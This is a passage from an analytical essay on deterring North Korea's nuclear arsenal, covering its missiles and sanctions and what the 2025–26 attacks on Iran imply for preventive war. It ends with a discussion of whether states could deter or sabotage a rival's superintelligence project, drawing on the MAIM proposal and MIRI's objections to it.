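The change to solid fuel matters most. Solid-fuel missiles are easier to move and hide, and crews can prepare them for launch more quickly, according to Fortune's (2025) report on a parade where Kim displayed at least three Hwasong-20s. Only a year earlier, state media had called the Hwasong-19 the "final and complete version" of the ICBM, according to The Nightly's *North Korean says intercontinental missile says it tested latest intercontinental missile*. In March 2026 North Korea said it had tested a motor about 20 per cent more powerful than the one it had shown the previous September. 38 North's *A New Rocket Motor Further Muddles North Korea’s Solid-Propellant ICBM Outlook* (2026) raised the possibility of yet another missile.

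Kim has put more effort into weapons that can hit South Korea, Japan and nearby American bases. He launched no ICBMs in 2025, and fewer ballistic missiles overall than in any of the previous three years, according to 38 North's *New Missiles But Fewer Launches, a Missile Sub Reveal* (2026). But he gave his air force a nuclear role that year, apparently with cruise missiles on lorries, and showed most of the hull of a nuclear-powered missile submarine. In July 2026 his navy tested "strategic" cruise missiles from a destroyer that had capsized at its launch ceremony the year before, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, July 7, 2026* (2026). Russia has fired North Korean short-range missiles at Ukraine, which has given their designers data on how they perform in combat.

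ICBMs that can survive a surprise attack lower the risk of war because they give Kim less reason to launch early, as missile submarines did for the superpowers. But many of his shorter-range missiles raise that risk because they can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda warn that an army fighting a state with such missiles may hit nuclear weapons while aiming at conventional ones. Kim could mistake an attack on his conventional missile batteries for an attempt to destroy his nuclear weapons.

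### The threat to end Kim's regime

American policy is that any North Korean nuclear attack on the South "will result in the end of that regime". In *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*, Bennett (2026) wrote that this threat had been a powerful deterrent but that the war on Iran had weakened it. On the first day of that war, American forces hit roughly 1,000 targets and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties, with unprecedented intelligence on where Iran's leaders were. The attackers killed many senior figures, but the system of government survived. Bennett thinks intelligence on Kim will almost certainly never be as good, and he notes that Kim's 2022 law provides for automatic retaliation.

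The argument is strong if Washington would answer a nuclear attack with conventional weapons alone. A president might well prefer that if Kim had used one small warhead against an air base or a ship. Even then, Korea differs from Iran because South Korea has a large army on the border that could invade the North, though Kim's remaining warheads would threaten it throughout.

A nuclear reply would be very different from the bombing of Iran. One American missile submarine carries about 90 warheads, most of them several times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. They could destroy the ministries, barracks, communications and transport that let Kim's government run the country. Carrying out Rice's threat to annihilate North Korea would therefore not require finding Kim in a tunnel. But a president may not want to kill millions of North Koreans in response to a limited attack.

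Kim may also take a different lesson from Iran than Bennett does. The government in Tehran survived, but its supreme leader did not, and Kim presumably cares more about his own life than about who would succeed him. Experts told The Korea Times (2026) in March that the war had probably made North Korea more anxious and more determined to keep its weapons. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argued that Trump's use of force against Iran sent a strong signal to anyone in either Korea who thought he was unwilling to fight. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, was more sceptical, noting that Israel had pressed Washington to attack Iran, while no comparable ally or lobby is pressing for regime change in North Korea. This is a good reason to doubt that Trump would start a war in Korea, but not to doubt that he would respond to a nuclear attack.

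Even if Kim accepted Bennett's argument that the Americans would have only an even chance of ending his regime, using a nuclear weapon in peacetime would still be a terrible gamble for him. The lower odds would matter more in a war he already expected to lose, so Bennett's argument is mainly about how a war in Korea might escalate.

Responsible Statecraft's *Turns out having nukes provided the US very little leverage* argues that America's nuclear arsenal neither made Iran give in nor stopped it from retaliating, including against a US air base in Qatar. But Washington was trying to force Iran to comply, which nuclear threats seldom achieve, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in reply. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether the American arsenal deters nuclear attack. It does suggest that Kim, if attacked, could hit American bases with conventional missiles and expect not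 to be annihilated in response.

### Interceptors against missiles

The United States has 44 interceptors designed to protect its territory from ICBMs, 40 in Alaska and four in California. It reached that number at the end of 2017 and plans to add 20 of a new type from about 2028. Since 1999 these interceptors and their prototypes have hit the target in 12 of 20 tests. The crews knew roughly when to expect the target, and only two of the tests, in 2017 and 2019, used a target with the range of an ICBM.

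American military intelligence estimated in May 2025 that North Korea had ten or fewer ICBMs and might have 50 by 2035. If each interceptor has a 60 per cent chance of a hit, four have a 97 per cent chance of stopping one missile (1 − 0.4⁴). Firing four at each of ten missiles would take 40 interceptors and leave a 23 per cent chance that at least one warhead got through.

Decoys would make the odds much worse. If each missile also released one convincing decoy, the same 40 interceptors would have to cover 20 objects, two for each, and the chance of stopping all ten warheads would fall to about 17 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the interceptors fail independently, but a shared design fault could make several miss at once. If the forecast for 2035 is right, 64 interceptors would face 50 missiles, and about 17 would get through on average even without decoys.

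These defences are still useful, because Kim could not be confident that one or two missiles would reach a city. He might have to threaten a large attack, which would invite a much larger reply. An American president who expected to stop most of a small attack might also be more willing to defend Seoul. But the interceptors cannot fully protect the United States, and if it adds more, Kim can build more missiles or decoys, probably at lower cost.

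South Korea and Japan have a harder problem, because North Korea has far more missiles that can reach them. In August 2024 Kim displayed 250 launchers for a short-range missile, each apparently able to hold four, though it is unclear how many missiles he has for them. The launchers of the American THAAD battery in South Korea hold 48 interceptors. South Korea has other defences, and Japan and the US Navy have interceptors on ships, but an intense war can use up stocks quickly. In June 2025 American forces reportedly fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors in twelve days while defending Israel, about a quarter of the US supply.

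North Korea also seems to be working on ways to evade these defences. In May 2026 it fired several kinds of weapon at once, probably to practise getting past South Korean and American interceptors, according to military assessments cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That October it launched a manoeuvrable missile that it said hit a target about 1,000 km away (*North Korea says hypersonic missile flew 1,000km, exceeding Seoul, Tokyo reports* (Kim, 2026)). Panda (2026), in *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*, called it the country's most significant new strategic weapon since the Hwasong-20. Defences aim interceptors using a missile's predicted path, so a missile that changes course late is harder to hit.

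### Sanctions after the Russian veto

The UN Security Council imposed its toughest sanctions on North Korea in 2016 and 2017, with Russia and China voting in favour. It banned the country's main exports, including coal, textiles and seafood, and limited its imports of refined oil to 500,000 barrels a year. But in May 2022 Russia and China vetoed new sanctions over that year's missile tests. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that had monitored violations since 2009, and China abstained. The panel closed at the end of April, but the sanctions remain in force because lifting them would require another resolution. Eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team. It can publish evidence, but it lacks the panel's UN mandate, and Russia and China can dismiss it as partisan.

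Russia had a motive to silence the monitors, since it was breaking the sanctions by buying North Korean shells and missiles for use in Ukraine. It also began shipping oil to North Korea that March, and by the autumn satellite images suggested that it had delivered more than a million barrels. South Korea's central bank estimates that the North Korean economy grew by 3.7 per cent in 2024, its fastest growth in eight years.

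Theft has given Kim income that trade sanctions cannot block. The UN panel investigated 58 suspected North Korean attacks on cryptocurrency firms between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea's recorded exports to China in 2024 were worth about $350 million, less than a quarter of the Bybit theft, although the thieves lose some of the money in laundering it.

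The pandemic came close to testing whether stricter sanctions would have stopped North Korea's weapons programme. Recorded trade between China and North Korea fell from about $5 billion in 2017 to $2.4 billion in 2018 as sanctions took effect. Kim then closed the border against Covid-19, and by 2021 trade was down to about $320 million, a deeper cut than any sanctions had achieved. In 2022 North Korea fired more ballistic missiles than in any previous year. It may have used stored parts, and years of sanctions may have slowed work that outsiders cannot see. But if losing more than nine-tenths of its trade with China did not stop the programme, the sanctions that Washington could realistically obtain were unlikely to.

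Sanctions were more useful as a bargaining tool, as Kim showed in Hanoi when he offered to close Yongbyon in return for sanctions relief. Russian arms orders and stolen cryptocurrency have since made relief less valuable to him, so Washington now has less to offer.

### Talks and the "line of no retreat"

Rice's advice to stop the reckless rhetoric has been followed most completely, by Trump, the president she was criticising. In August 2026 he described North Korea as "unthreatening and respectful" (Sohn and Lee, 2026, *The Goldilocks Fallacy*). The calmer language has not brought disarmament any closer.

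North Korea repeatedly ruled out denuclearisation in 2026. In March it revised its constitution to describe itself as a "responsible" nuclear weapons state, according to Han. In June, after the United States, Japan and South Korea repeated their call for denuclearisation, a government spokesperson said the North's position was "irreversible" (AFP's *North Korea says nuclear status 'irreversible'* (2026)). In September Kim Kang Il, the vice defence minister, told a security conference in Beijing that nuclear status was "the line of no retreat" and denuclearisation a "daydream". The Jerusalem Post's *North Korea says US-led arms buildup justifies expanding nuclear force* also quoted Kim Yo Jong's claim that the matter was settled "physically and legally". In October Kim Jong Un opened a museum of his missiles and other weapons and promised to keep developing them, Zwirko (2026) reported in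 *Kim Jong Un opens new weapons museum*.

Such statements are easy to make, and North Korea had made similar ones before it agreed to talks in 2018. They are better evidence that Kim will not disarm than that he would refuse every limit on his weapons. He has said he would talk if Washington dropped its demand for denuclearisation, which leaves room for a deal on testing, production or the number of missiles.

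Rice also wanted help from China, and there is less of it now than in 2017. AFP noted that neither government mentioned denuclearisation in its account of Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit to Pyongyang in June 2026. Trump and Kim did not meet around the Asia-Pacific summit in China that November. Trump had said that month that Xi would play a major role in deciding whether they met (Ha, 2026, *Korean Peninsula Update, November 18, 2026*).

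That same month, the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, urged a change of policy in *Old Assumptions, New Realities*, a report by eight American and South Korean experts. According to Ji (2026) in *Allies must rewrite old playbook for today's Northeast Asia*, they think the allies' policies date from before North Korea's arsenal grew, the rivalry between the United States and China sharpened, and Russia's war drew Moscow and Pyongyang together. They also see the allies' priorities diverging, as Washington concentrates on China and Seoul on the North. In earlier briefs, summarised in its *New Research*, the institute had urged Trump to learn from the failed talks of 2018–19 and try a more restrained approach to both Koreas.

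This is close to Rice's view that Washington needed a policy for the weapons that existed. Ahn (2026), however, argued in *Washington’s Cold Peace Is Seoul’s Hot Risk* that an agreement would only relocate the risk if it reduced the threat to American territory but left South Korea in as much danger and with more responsibility for its own defence. A limit on ICBMs alone would have this effect, since Kim could keep every missile aimed at Seoul. A halt to the production of bomb material would help both allies, but inspectors would have to visit plants whose locations North Korea has never declared.

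### Was the growth a price of toleration?

The United States never adopted Rice's programme as a whole. Trump left office in 2021 without a deal. Under Joe Biden the American and North Korean governments had little contact, but denuclearisation remained the official American goal. In practice the United States tolerated the weapons while refusing to say so, and North Korea's arsenal grew throughout.

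Supporters of prevention can argue that toleration helped the arsenal grow. China enforced sanctions most strictly when it feared an American attack, and relaxed enforcement once the danger passed. On this view, Washington gave up its best means of pressing Beijing when it stopped threatening war. But a threat of war loses force if it goes unfulfilled for years. Continued threats also would not have changed Russia's need for shells, which damaged the sanctions more than anything Washington decided about Korea.

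The timing of Kim's weapons plans also suggests that he would have expanded his arsenal under any policy short of war. In January 2021 he publicly listed the weapons he wanted, including solid-fuel ICBMs, smaller warheads, manoeuvrable missiles and a nuclear-powered submarine. This was more than a year before Russia invaded Ukraine, while North Korea was cut off from almost all trade. 38 North's *North Korea Tests New Theater Launch Platforms* (2026) reported that he was still enlarging his capacity to make bomb material, missiles and mobile launchers.

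North Korea's arsenal may have grown less if Washington had been willing to tolerate more. Bernal (2026), in *America's North Korea strategy needs a dose of reality*, blames the deadlock on Washington's insistence on denuclearisation first, which she thinks gave Pyongyang time to find other options. The best example is Kim's offer in Hanoi to close Yongbyon in return for sanctions relief. Yongbyon made all of North Korea's plutonium and an unknown share of its uranium. If it made half of the country's bomb material, closing it might have prevented about 20 of the 40 or so warheads added since then. But Kim might have cheated, or spent the money from sanctions relief on his other plants, so the number prevented could have been much smaller.

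The growth still supports the argument that waiting would make a later war worse, because Kim has more warheads to fire than in 2017. But it does not mean the United States should attack now, because a strike that destroyed nine-tenths of the arsenal would leave Kim with about six warheads today, compared with two or three in 2017.

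## What do the attacks on Iran show about prevention?

In 2025 and 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran in a way close to what McMaster had been prepared to consider for North Korea. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but it had enriched uranium almost to the level a bomb needs. It was an easier target than North Korea in 2017, because it could not strike back with nuclear weapons and had no enemy capital within range of its artillery. Failure in Iran would therefore be strong evidence against attacking North Korea, while success would be weaker evidence in favour.

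### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel began the first campaign on 13 June 2025, bombing nuclear plants, missile sites and air defences and killing senior officers and nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft dropped their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Natanz and at Fordow, which lies under a mountain. An American submarine fired cruise missiles at the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the sites. Iran fired missiles at an American air base in Qatar, with enough warning that nobody died there, and the fighting stopped on 24 June. The Iranian government counted more than 1,000 dead, and Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

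By 29 December Trump was threatening to act "immediately" if Iran tried to rebuild its nuclear programme (Davenport, 2026, *Trump Threatens New Military Action Against Iran*). His envoy Steve Witkoff and his son-in-law, Jared Kushner, then led the American side in talks with Iran. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* argued that Witkoff lacked the technical knowledge for the job, and that his mistaken accounts probably helped convince Trump that Iran was not negotiating seriously.

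The second attack began on 28 February 2026 and had much wider aims. Trump promised to destroy Iran's missiles and navy as well as keep it from getting a bomb, and he urged Iranians to take over their government. The opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials. The war killed thousands of people in Iran. Iran hit back at Israel and the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried 20 per cent of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

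A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum in June. Under the draft that officials read to reporters, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them (AP, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The two governments left the rest of the nuclear dispute to later talks, which stalled.

In early December 2026 the conflict continued at a lower level. CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reported that Iran had seven non-negotiable conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and that an American blockade had turned back at least 163 vessels. American forces said they had guided more than 4,000 ships out of the Gulf with 2 billion barrels of oil, about as much as passed through the strait in 100 days before the war. American aircraft were also bombing missile sites along the coast, according to International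 Business Times' *Iran Has Stepped Up Attacks in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in May that some Iranian officials put the bomb damage at $300 billion to $1 trillion. They were seeking reparations, so they had reason to choose a high figure. Americans paid more for fuel. After the Republicans lost the November midterm elections, Vice President JD Vance said, "The reason we lost is the war." Trump admitted the war had raised costs but said he would "do it again because long term, it's the only answer", according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

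### What is left of the nuclear programme

The bombing of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception is a plant at Isfahan that Iran declared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, on 12 June 2025. IAEA inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel attacked first. The inspectors still do not know exactly where the plant is, what state it is in or whether it contains nuclear material.

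The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent as of 13 June 2025, but it can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). By the agency's rule of thumb, 42 kg of such uranium is enough for one bomb after further enrichment, so the stockpile could supply about ten. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said in March 2026 that he believed a significant amount was in tunnels at Isfahan. In November the agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance.

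Uranium at 60 per cent matters because most of the work of enriching it for a weapon is already done. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that fuels a bomb, and weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 per cent. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Producing 1 kg at 90 per cent takes roughly 190 units from natural uranium but only about two from uranium at 60 per cent.

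Enriching enough uranium for one bomb, taken as 25 kg, would therefore take fewer than 60 more units. If each of Iran's better centrifuges produces five units a year, 170 of them could do this in under a month. A country with this uranium could lose nearly all its centrifuges and still be close to having bomb fuel, if it could hide and run a few hundred. Iran would then have to turn the uranium into metal and build a working weapon, and the attacks damaged facilities and killed specialists it would need for that.

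### Did force work?

Iran has no known nuclear weapon, and there is no public evidence that it has enriched uranium since June 2025. Before the attacks, American officials thought Iran could produce enough material for a bomb in a week or two. IntelliNews' *Iran-US talks back on the table?* said the first strikes had effectively stopped uranium processing. Narang and Vaddi, who worry about the example the attacks set for other governments, still judged in 2025 that an Iranian bomb was "likely far out of reach". Israeli intelligence has also penetrated the Iranian government so deeply that a secret effort to finish a bomb would be very risky.

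Supporters of the attacks can add that the retaliation was milder than many had feared. 38 North reports that Israeli assessments on the eve of the 2025 campaign projected heavy civilian casualties, but the actual toll in Israel was much lower.

The strikes may not have delayed Iran's programme for long. The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that they had set it back by one to two years, and an earlier preliminary assessment by its intelligence agency, which was leaked, had suggested only months. Both estimates are well below the four or five years by which Robert Johnson expected an attack to delay China's programme. The United States attacked Iran again after eight months, but it also wanted to destroy missiles and weaken the regime, so it cannot have been responding only to nuclear work. In December 2026 Trump was already saying that new Israeli strikes would "make sense".

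The attacks also ended the inspections that outsiders had relied on to know how much uranium Iran had. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". The attacks had shrunk Iran's programme, but inspectors could no longer measure what remained. After two campaigns Washington was still trying to negotiate over the uranium, and RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reported that Tehran refused to send it abroad. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had shipped out almost all its enriched uranium without a war. Trump left that deal in 2018, and Iran began enriching to 60 per cent three years later.

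It is harder to tell whether the bombing made Iran want a weapon more. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building one and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003. The 2026 attacks killed Khamenei and showed his successors that his restraint had not protected him. Members of parliament submitted a bill in September to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) described an intense argument in November among the public and powerful people.

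Such debates are weak evidence of a decision, because Iranian politicians have threatened to leave the treaty before and the threat is useful in bargaining. But the incentive to build a bomb has clearly grown. Iraq's secret effort after the 1981 Osirak raid shows that a government can respond to bombing by trying harder to build one, and Iran starts with far more uranium and expertise than Iraq had.

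Force has so far delayed an Iranian bomb, but it has caused great harm and has not removed the material for one. Whether the delay was worth that harm depends on what Iran would have done otherwise. The attacks prevented little if Khamenei would have stayed just short of a bomb for the rest of his life, but the delay may have been valuable if Iran was going to build one within a year or two.

### What this implies for an attack on North Korea

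The missing uranium is the most discouraging result for anyone who wanted to attack North Korea in 2017. The United States and Israel had exceptional intelligence, control of the sky and months to search, but they could not account for uranium that could make about ten bombs. In North Korea the attackers would have been looking for finished warheads, and losing track of even one or two could have led to the destruction of a city.

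The first campaign offers more support for a "bloody nose" strike. The United States hit Iran hard, and Iran's leaders chose a reply meant to end the fighting. Critics of a limited strike on North Korea had doubted that Kim would show such restraint, but Iran's response shows that a hostile dictatorship sometimes will.

But Iran held back only while it could believe that the Americans meant to stop after destroying three nuclear sites. In 2026, when they killed its leader and called for an uprising, it closed the Strait of Hormuz and attacked across the region. The size of its response seems to have depended on how threatened the regime felt. Kim would have had more trouble believing that an attack was limited, because he relied on his nuclear weapons to keep his regime in power.

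### Why Iran and not North Korea?

A common explanation for why Iran was attacked and North Korea was not is that Kim has the bomb and Iran's leaders did not. Newser's *Iran War May Be Fortifying Kim Jong Un's Faith in Nukes* quotes Ankit Panda: "nobody is bombing North Korea today". He wrote that Iran had "stopped in the worst possible middle ground".

This explanation is incomplete, because nobody bombed North Korea before it had nuclear weapons either. In 1969, a year after seizing the Pueblo, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. President Nixon considered striking back but decided against it. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon and did not. In 2003, three years before its first nuclear test, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and restarted its reactor. The United States did not attack it, and was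 instead invading Iraq, which turned out to have no nuclear programme.

| | North Korea in 1994 | North Korea in 2017 | Iran in June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | None tested; perhaps enough plutonium for one or two | Between 10 and 60 warheads, depending on the estimate | None |
| Main means of retaliation | Artillery facing Seoul | Artillery, and missiles able to reach Seoul and Tokyo | Missiles and drones; its strongest ally, Hezbollah, already badly weakened |
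| Great power bound by treaty to defend it | China | China | None |
| Neighbour most at risk | South Korea opposed an attack | South Korea opposed an attack | Israel began the attack |

Like Iran in 2025, North Korea in 1994 had no tested bomb, but the two differed on every other point in the table. The bomb cannot have been essential to North Korea's safety then, although the possibility that it had one or two may have made American planners more cautious.

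The artillery facing Seoul probably mattered more. American commanders estimated in 1994 that a war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. For many years Iran had a similar deterrent in Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it armed, which had well over 100,000 rockets and missiles aimed at Israel. Throughout that time Israel threatened to attack Iran's nuclear plants but did not. It crippled Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024, damaged Iran's air defences that October, and attacked the nuclear programme in June 2025. The timing suggests that the threat of conventional retaliation had been protecting Iran too, until Israel removed much of it.

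Foreign backing is a weaker explanation. North Korea's 1961 treaty with China promises military help if it is attacked, and since 2024 it has had a similar promise from Russia. Iran's 2025 treaty with Russia contains no such promise, and neither Russia nor China fought for Iran. But North Korea's allies were at their least dependable in 1994, when Moscow was abandoning its defence treaty with Pyongyang and Beijing had recently established relations with Seoul. If great-power backing had mattered most, an attack would have been most likely then, but none came.

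38 North's June 2026 comparison gives most weight to whether the neighbouring country was willing to endure a war. It argues that Israel was willing to do so to stop Iraq, Syria and Iran, but South Korea never was to stop the North. When President Kim Young-sam learned of the American plan in June 1994, he summoned the US ambassador, James Laney, and pleaded against it. He told Clinton that a war would kill countless people and wreck the economy, and that allowing one would be a sin "before history and the Korean people". His successors Kim Dae-jung and Roh Moo-hyun also ruled out force.

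Israeli leaders reasoned the other way. After the 1981 raid on Osirak, Prime Minister Menachem Begin made it a doctrine that Israel would not let an enemy in the region acquire nuclear weapons, and memories of the Holocaust gave the doctrine great force. Later governments accepted greater risks. In 1981 Begin worried mainly about the pilots and Israel's new peace with Egypt. In 2007 Israel feared Syrian retaliation, so it kept quiet about its raid to let President Assad avoid a war. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israelis were more willing to fight early, because letting a threat grow had ended in disaster.

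This helps to explain what the bomb cannot, but a neighbour's attitude is hard to separate from how exposed it is to retaliation. South Koreans opposed a war in 1994 largely because North Korean artillery faced Seoul, while Israel is about 1,000 km from Iran. 38 North acknowledges this difference, and notes that many South Koreans also hoped to reunite with the North one day, but argues that leaders still had a choice. It cites Kim Young-sam, who privately told an American diplomat 14 years later that a strike would have left everyone better off. But by then he was no longer responsible for evacuating Seoul, and his regret does not show that South Koreans would have supported a war.

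It is also uncertain whether Kim Young-sam's objections stopped the Americans, since the story comes mostly from his own memoir. Clinton's advisers were still discussing reinforcements when Jimmy Carter, the former president, telephoned from Pyongyang to say that Kim Il Sung would freeze the programme. Without that call, Clinton might have gone ahead with a strike despite Seoul's objections.

The threat of retaliation against Seoul, and South Korea's refusal to risk it, therefore seem to have protected the North long enough for it to build a bomb. The bomb has probably since become its most important protection. If Anderson and Press are right that shelling would kill thousands rather than hundreds of thousands, artillery alone might no longer deter a determined attacker, but several dozen nuclear warheads would.

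### Trump's explanation

On 29 September 2026 a reporter asked Trump why North Korea could have nuclear weapons if Iran could not. Trump called the question interesting and said that other presidents, in office when North Korea developed its weapons, could have stopped it but had not. He added that Kim was his friend and probably liked nobody else in the world. The fullest account came from Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site. Hindustan Times' *‘Kim Jong Un a friend’* (2026) also quoted Trump as calling North Korea's arsenal "pretty large".

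His history is only partly right. North Korea built its first bombs under earlier presidents, but during Trump's first year in office it acquired the long-range missiles that McMaster called intolerable, and it has added most of its warheads since then.

In 2017 the Trump administration insisted that "accept and deter" was unacceptable, and that September Trump told the United Nations that denuclearisation was North Korea's "only acceptable future". Nine years later he was explaining why he tolerated the weapons. That was the first half of Rice's position, but his reasons were different. She thought Kim's wish to survive would restrain him whether or not he liked the American president. Trump's policy rests on his friendship with Kim, so it could change after one quarrel, or when Trump leaves office in January 2029.

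The other part of his answer implies a policy of preventing countries from getting the bomb but tolerating those that already have it. This is defensible because attacking a country is far more dangerous once it can retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it also gives governments that want the bomb a reason to hurry, and Narang and Vaddi expect them to do so.

Brookings made a more careful case for treating the two countries differently when North Korea had tested only three nuclear devices. It argued that outside pressure was more likely to change Iran's decisions than North Korea's, and that an Iranian bomb would do more to spread nuclear weapons. But if Iran was more open to persuasion, that was a reason to bargain with it first.

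### How North Korea reacted

Pyongyang condemned the attacks on Iran, though Justin McCurry of the Guardian called its response to the 2026 war "nuanced", according to Newser. McCurry thought the war had probably reinforced Kim's decision to build a nuclear arsenal. *The CRINKs' quest for the bomb*, an essay in Engelsberg Ideas, argued that strikes on Iran only confirmed what North Korea had concluded from the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

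Kim had set out most of his weapons plans by January 2021 and declared North Korea's nuclear status irreversible in 2022, so the later attacks on Iran cannot explain either decision. They may have had more effect on his view of negotiations. In June 2025 Israel attacked two days before Iranian and American officials were due to meet, and in February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked after several weeks of talks. Kim could reasonably conclude that negotiating with Washington offers little protection against attack. He would then be less willing to admit inspectors, whose reports on his plants would also help the Americans choose targets.

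## Could a rival's advanced AI be tolerated and deterred?

Governments may soon face the same choice over artificial intelligence that divided Rice and McMaster over North Korea. If a rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, a government can let the rival finish and deter it from misusing the result, or try to stop the work. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind.

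People who want to stop a rival from building advanced AI fear that the rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that other states could no longer resist it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2014, and *Counter considerations on AI arms races* quotes his definition of it as an advantage big enough for "complete world domination".

A small lead could grow that large if AI took over improving AI. If each side's AI doubles in research power every year, a leader six months ahead has AI about 1.4 times as powerful as the follower's. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lead would make it 64 times as powerful. The follower would still reach the same point six months later, so the lead would be decisive only if the leader could use it before then. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) makes a similar distinction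 between early gains that soon fade and advantages that reinforce themselves.

### Sabotage as a form of prevention

The best-known proposal for prevention comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded a company that supplied data to AI developers. Under their proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them.

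They reason that a rival in control of a superintelligence could dominate other states, and that a rival that lost control of one might get everyone killed. They therefore expect governments to attack such projects. A government might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and then bomb the data centres where companies train and run AI. If that failed, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

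MAIM is closer to McMaster's position than to Rice's, although its name recalls mutual assured destruction. A nuclear deterrent threatens to punish a rival after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to wreck a rival's project before the rival has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja accepted this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), a reply to critics. They compared MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme and called both pre-emption. Strictly speaking, both are preventive, because they target a capability that the rival has not finished and might never use.

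MAIM would still allow more than McMaster would. A rival could keep using and improving AI as long as it avoided the most dangerous kind of research, which Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, where AI systems design their own successors without human help. They also want governments to discuss which steps would bring sabotage, to accept inspections, and to avoid fortifying data centres in ways that look like preparation for a dash to superintelligence. They hope this will give states some years to agree on something more stable.

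AI development is currently easy to disrupt. As Hendrycks and Khoja point out, the biggest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and the best chips depend on a fragile supply chain. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only by spending time and money it would rather put into the race.

### Would the threat work?

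The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, agrees that states will not passively accept a rival's advanced AI. But in *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. It lists seven conditions for deterrence. The rival must be unable to avoid crossing the red line, outsiders must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand it. The state making the threat must be able and willing to act. The penalty must outweigh the gain, and the rival must base its decisions on what it could gain or lose.

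Fully automated research makes a poor red line because it comes late, perhaps only weeks or months before superintelligence. Developers also approach it gradually, with each new model doing a little more of the work, so a rival can advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they often add abilities after training it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can deter too. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring nuclear retaliation, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. But the comparison supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument less than it seems to, because shutting down a power grid is a hostile act wherever the red line is, while AI research is routine work for companies in both countries.

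MIRI's other main objection is that sabotage mostly just delays a project. Developers keep copies of their work and can return to the last good version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed them without stopping them.

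A simple calculation shows why delay may be too weak a threat. Let V be what a state expects to gain from superintelligence, K what it loses by trying, and s the chance that sabotage stops it for good. Trying is then worth (1 − s) × V − K on average. If giving up is worth nothing, sabotage deters only if

s > 1 − K/V

If the prize is worth ten times what a state would lose by trying, sabotage must have more than a 90 per cent chance of success to deter it. If the prize is worth a hundred times as much, the chance must be more than 99 per cent. A state that expects its rival to win the race will see giving up as a loss, so sabotage must be even more likely to succeed. Heavier punishment would make a state lose more by trying, but it would also bring the two countries closer to war.

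Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Sabotage would make the rival spend money on protection, push it towards less dangerous research methods and show how far it was prepared to go. This is a reasonable case for slowing a rival down, but a smaller claim than the name "mutual assured AI malfunction" suggests.

### False alarms and escalation

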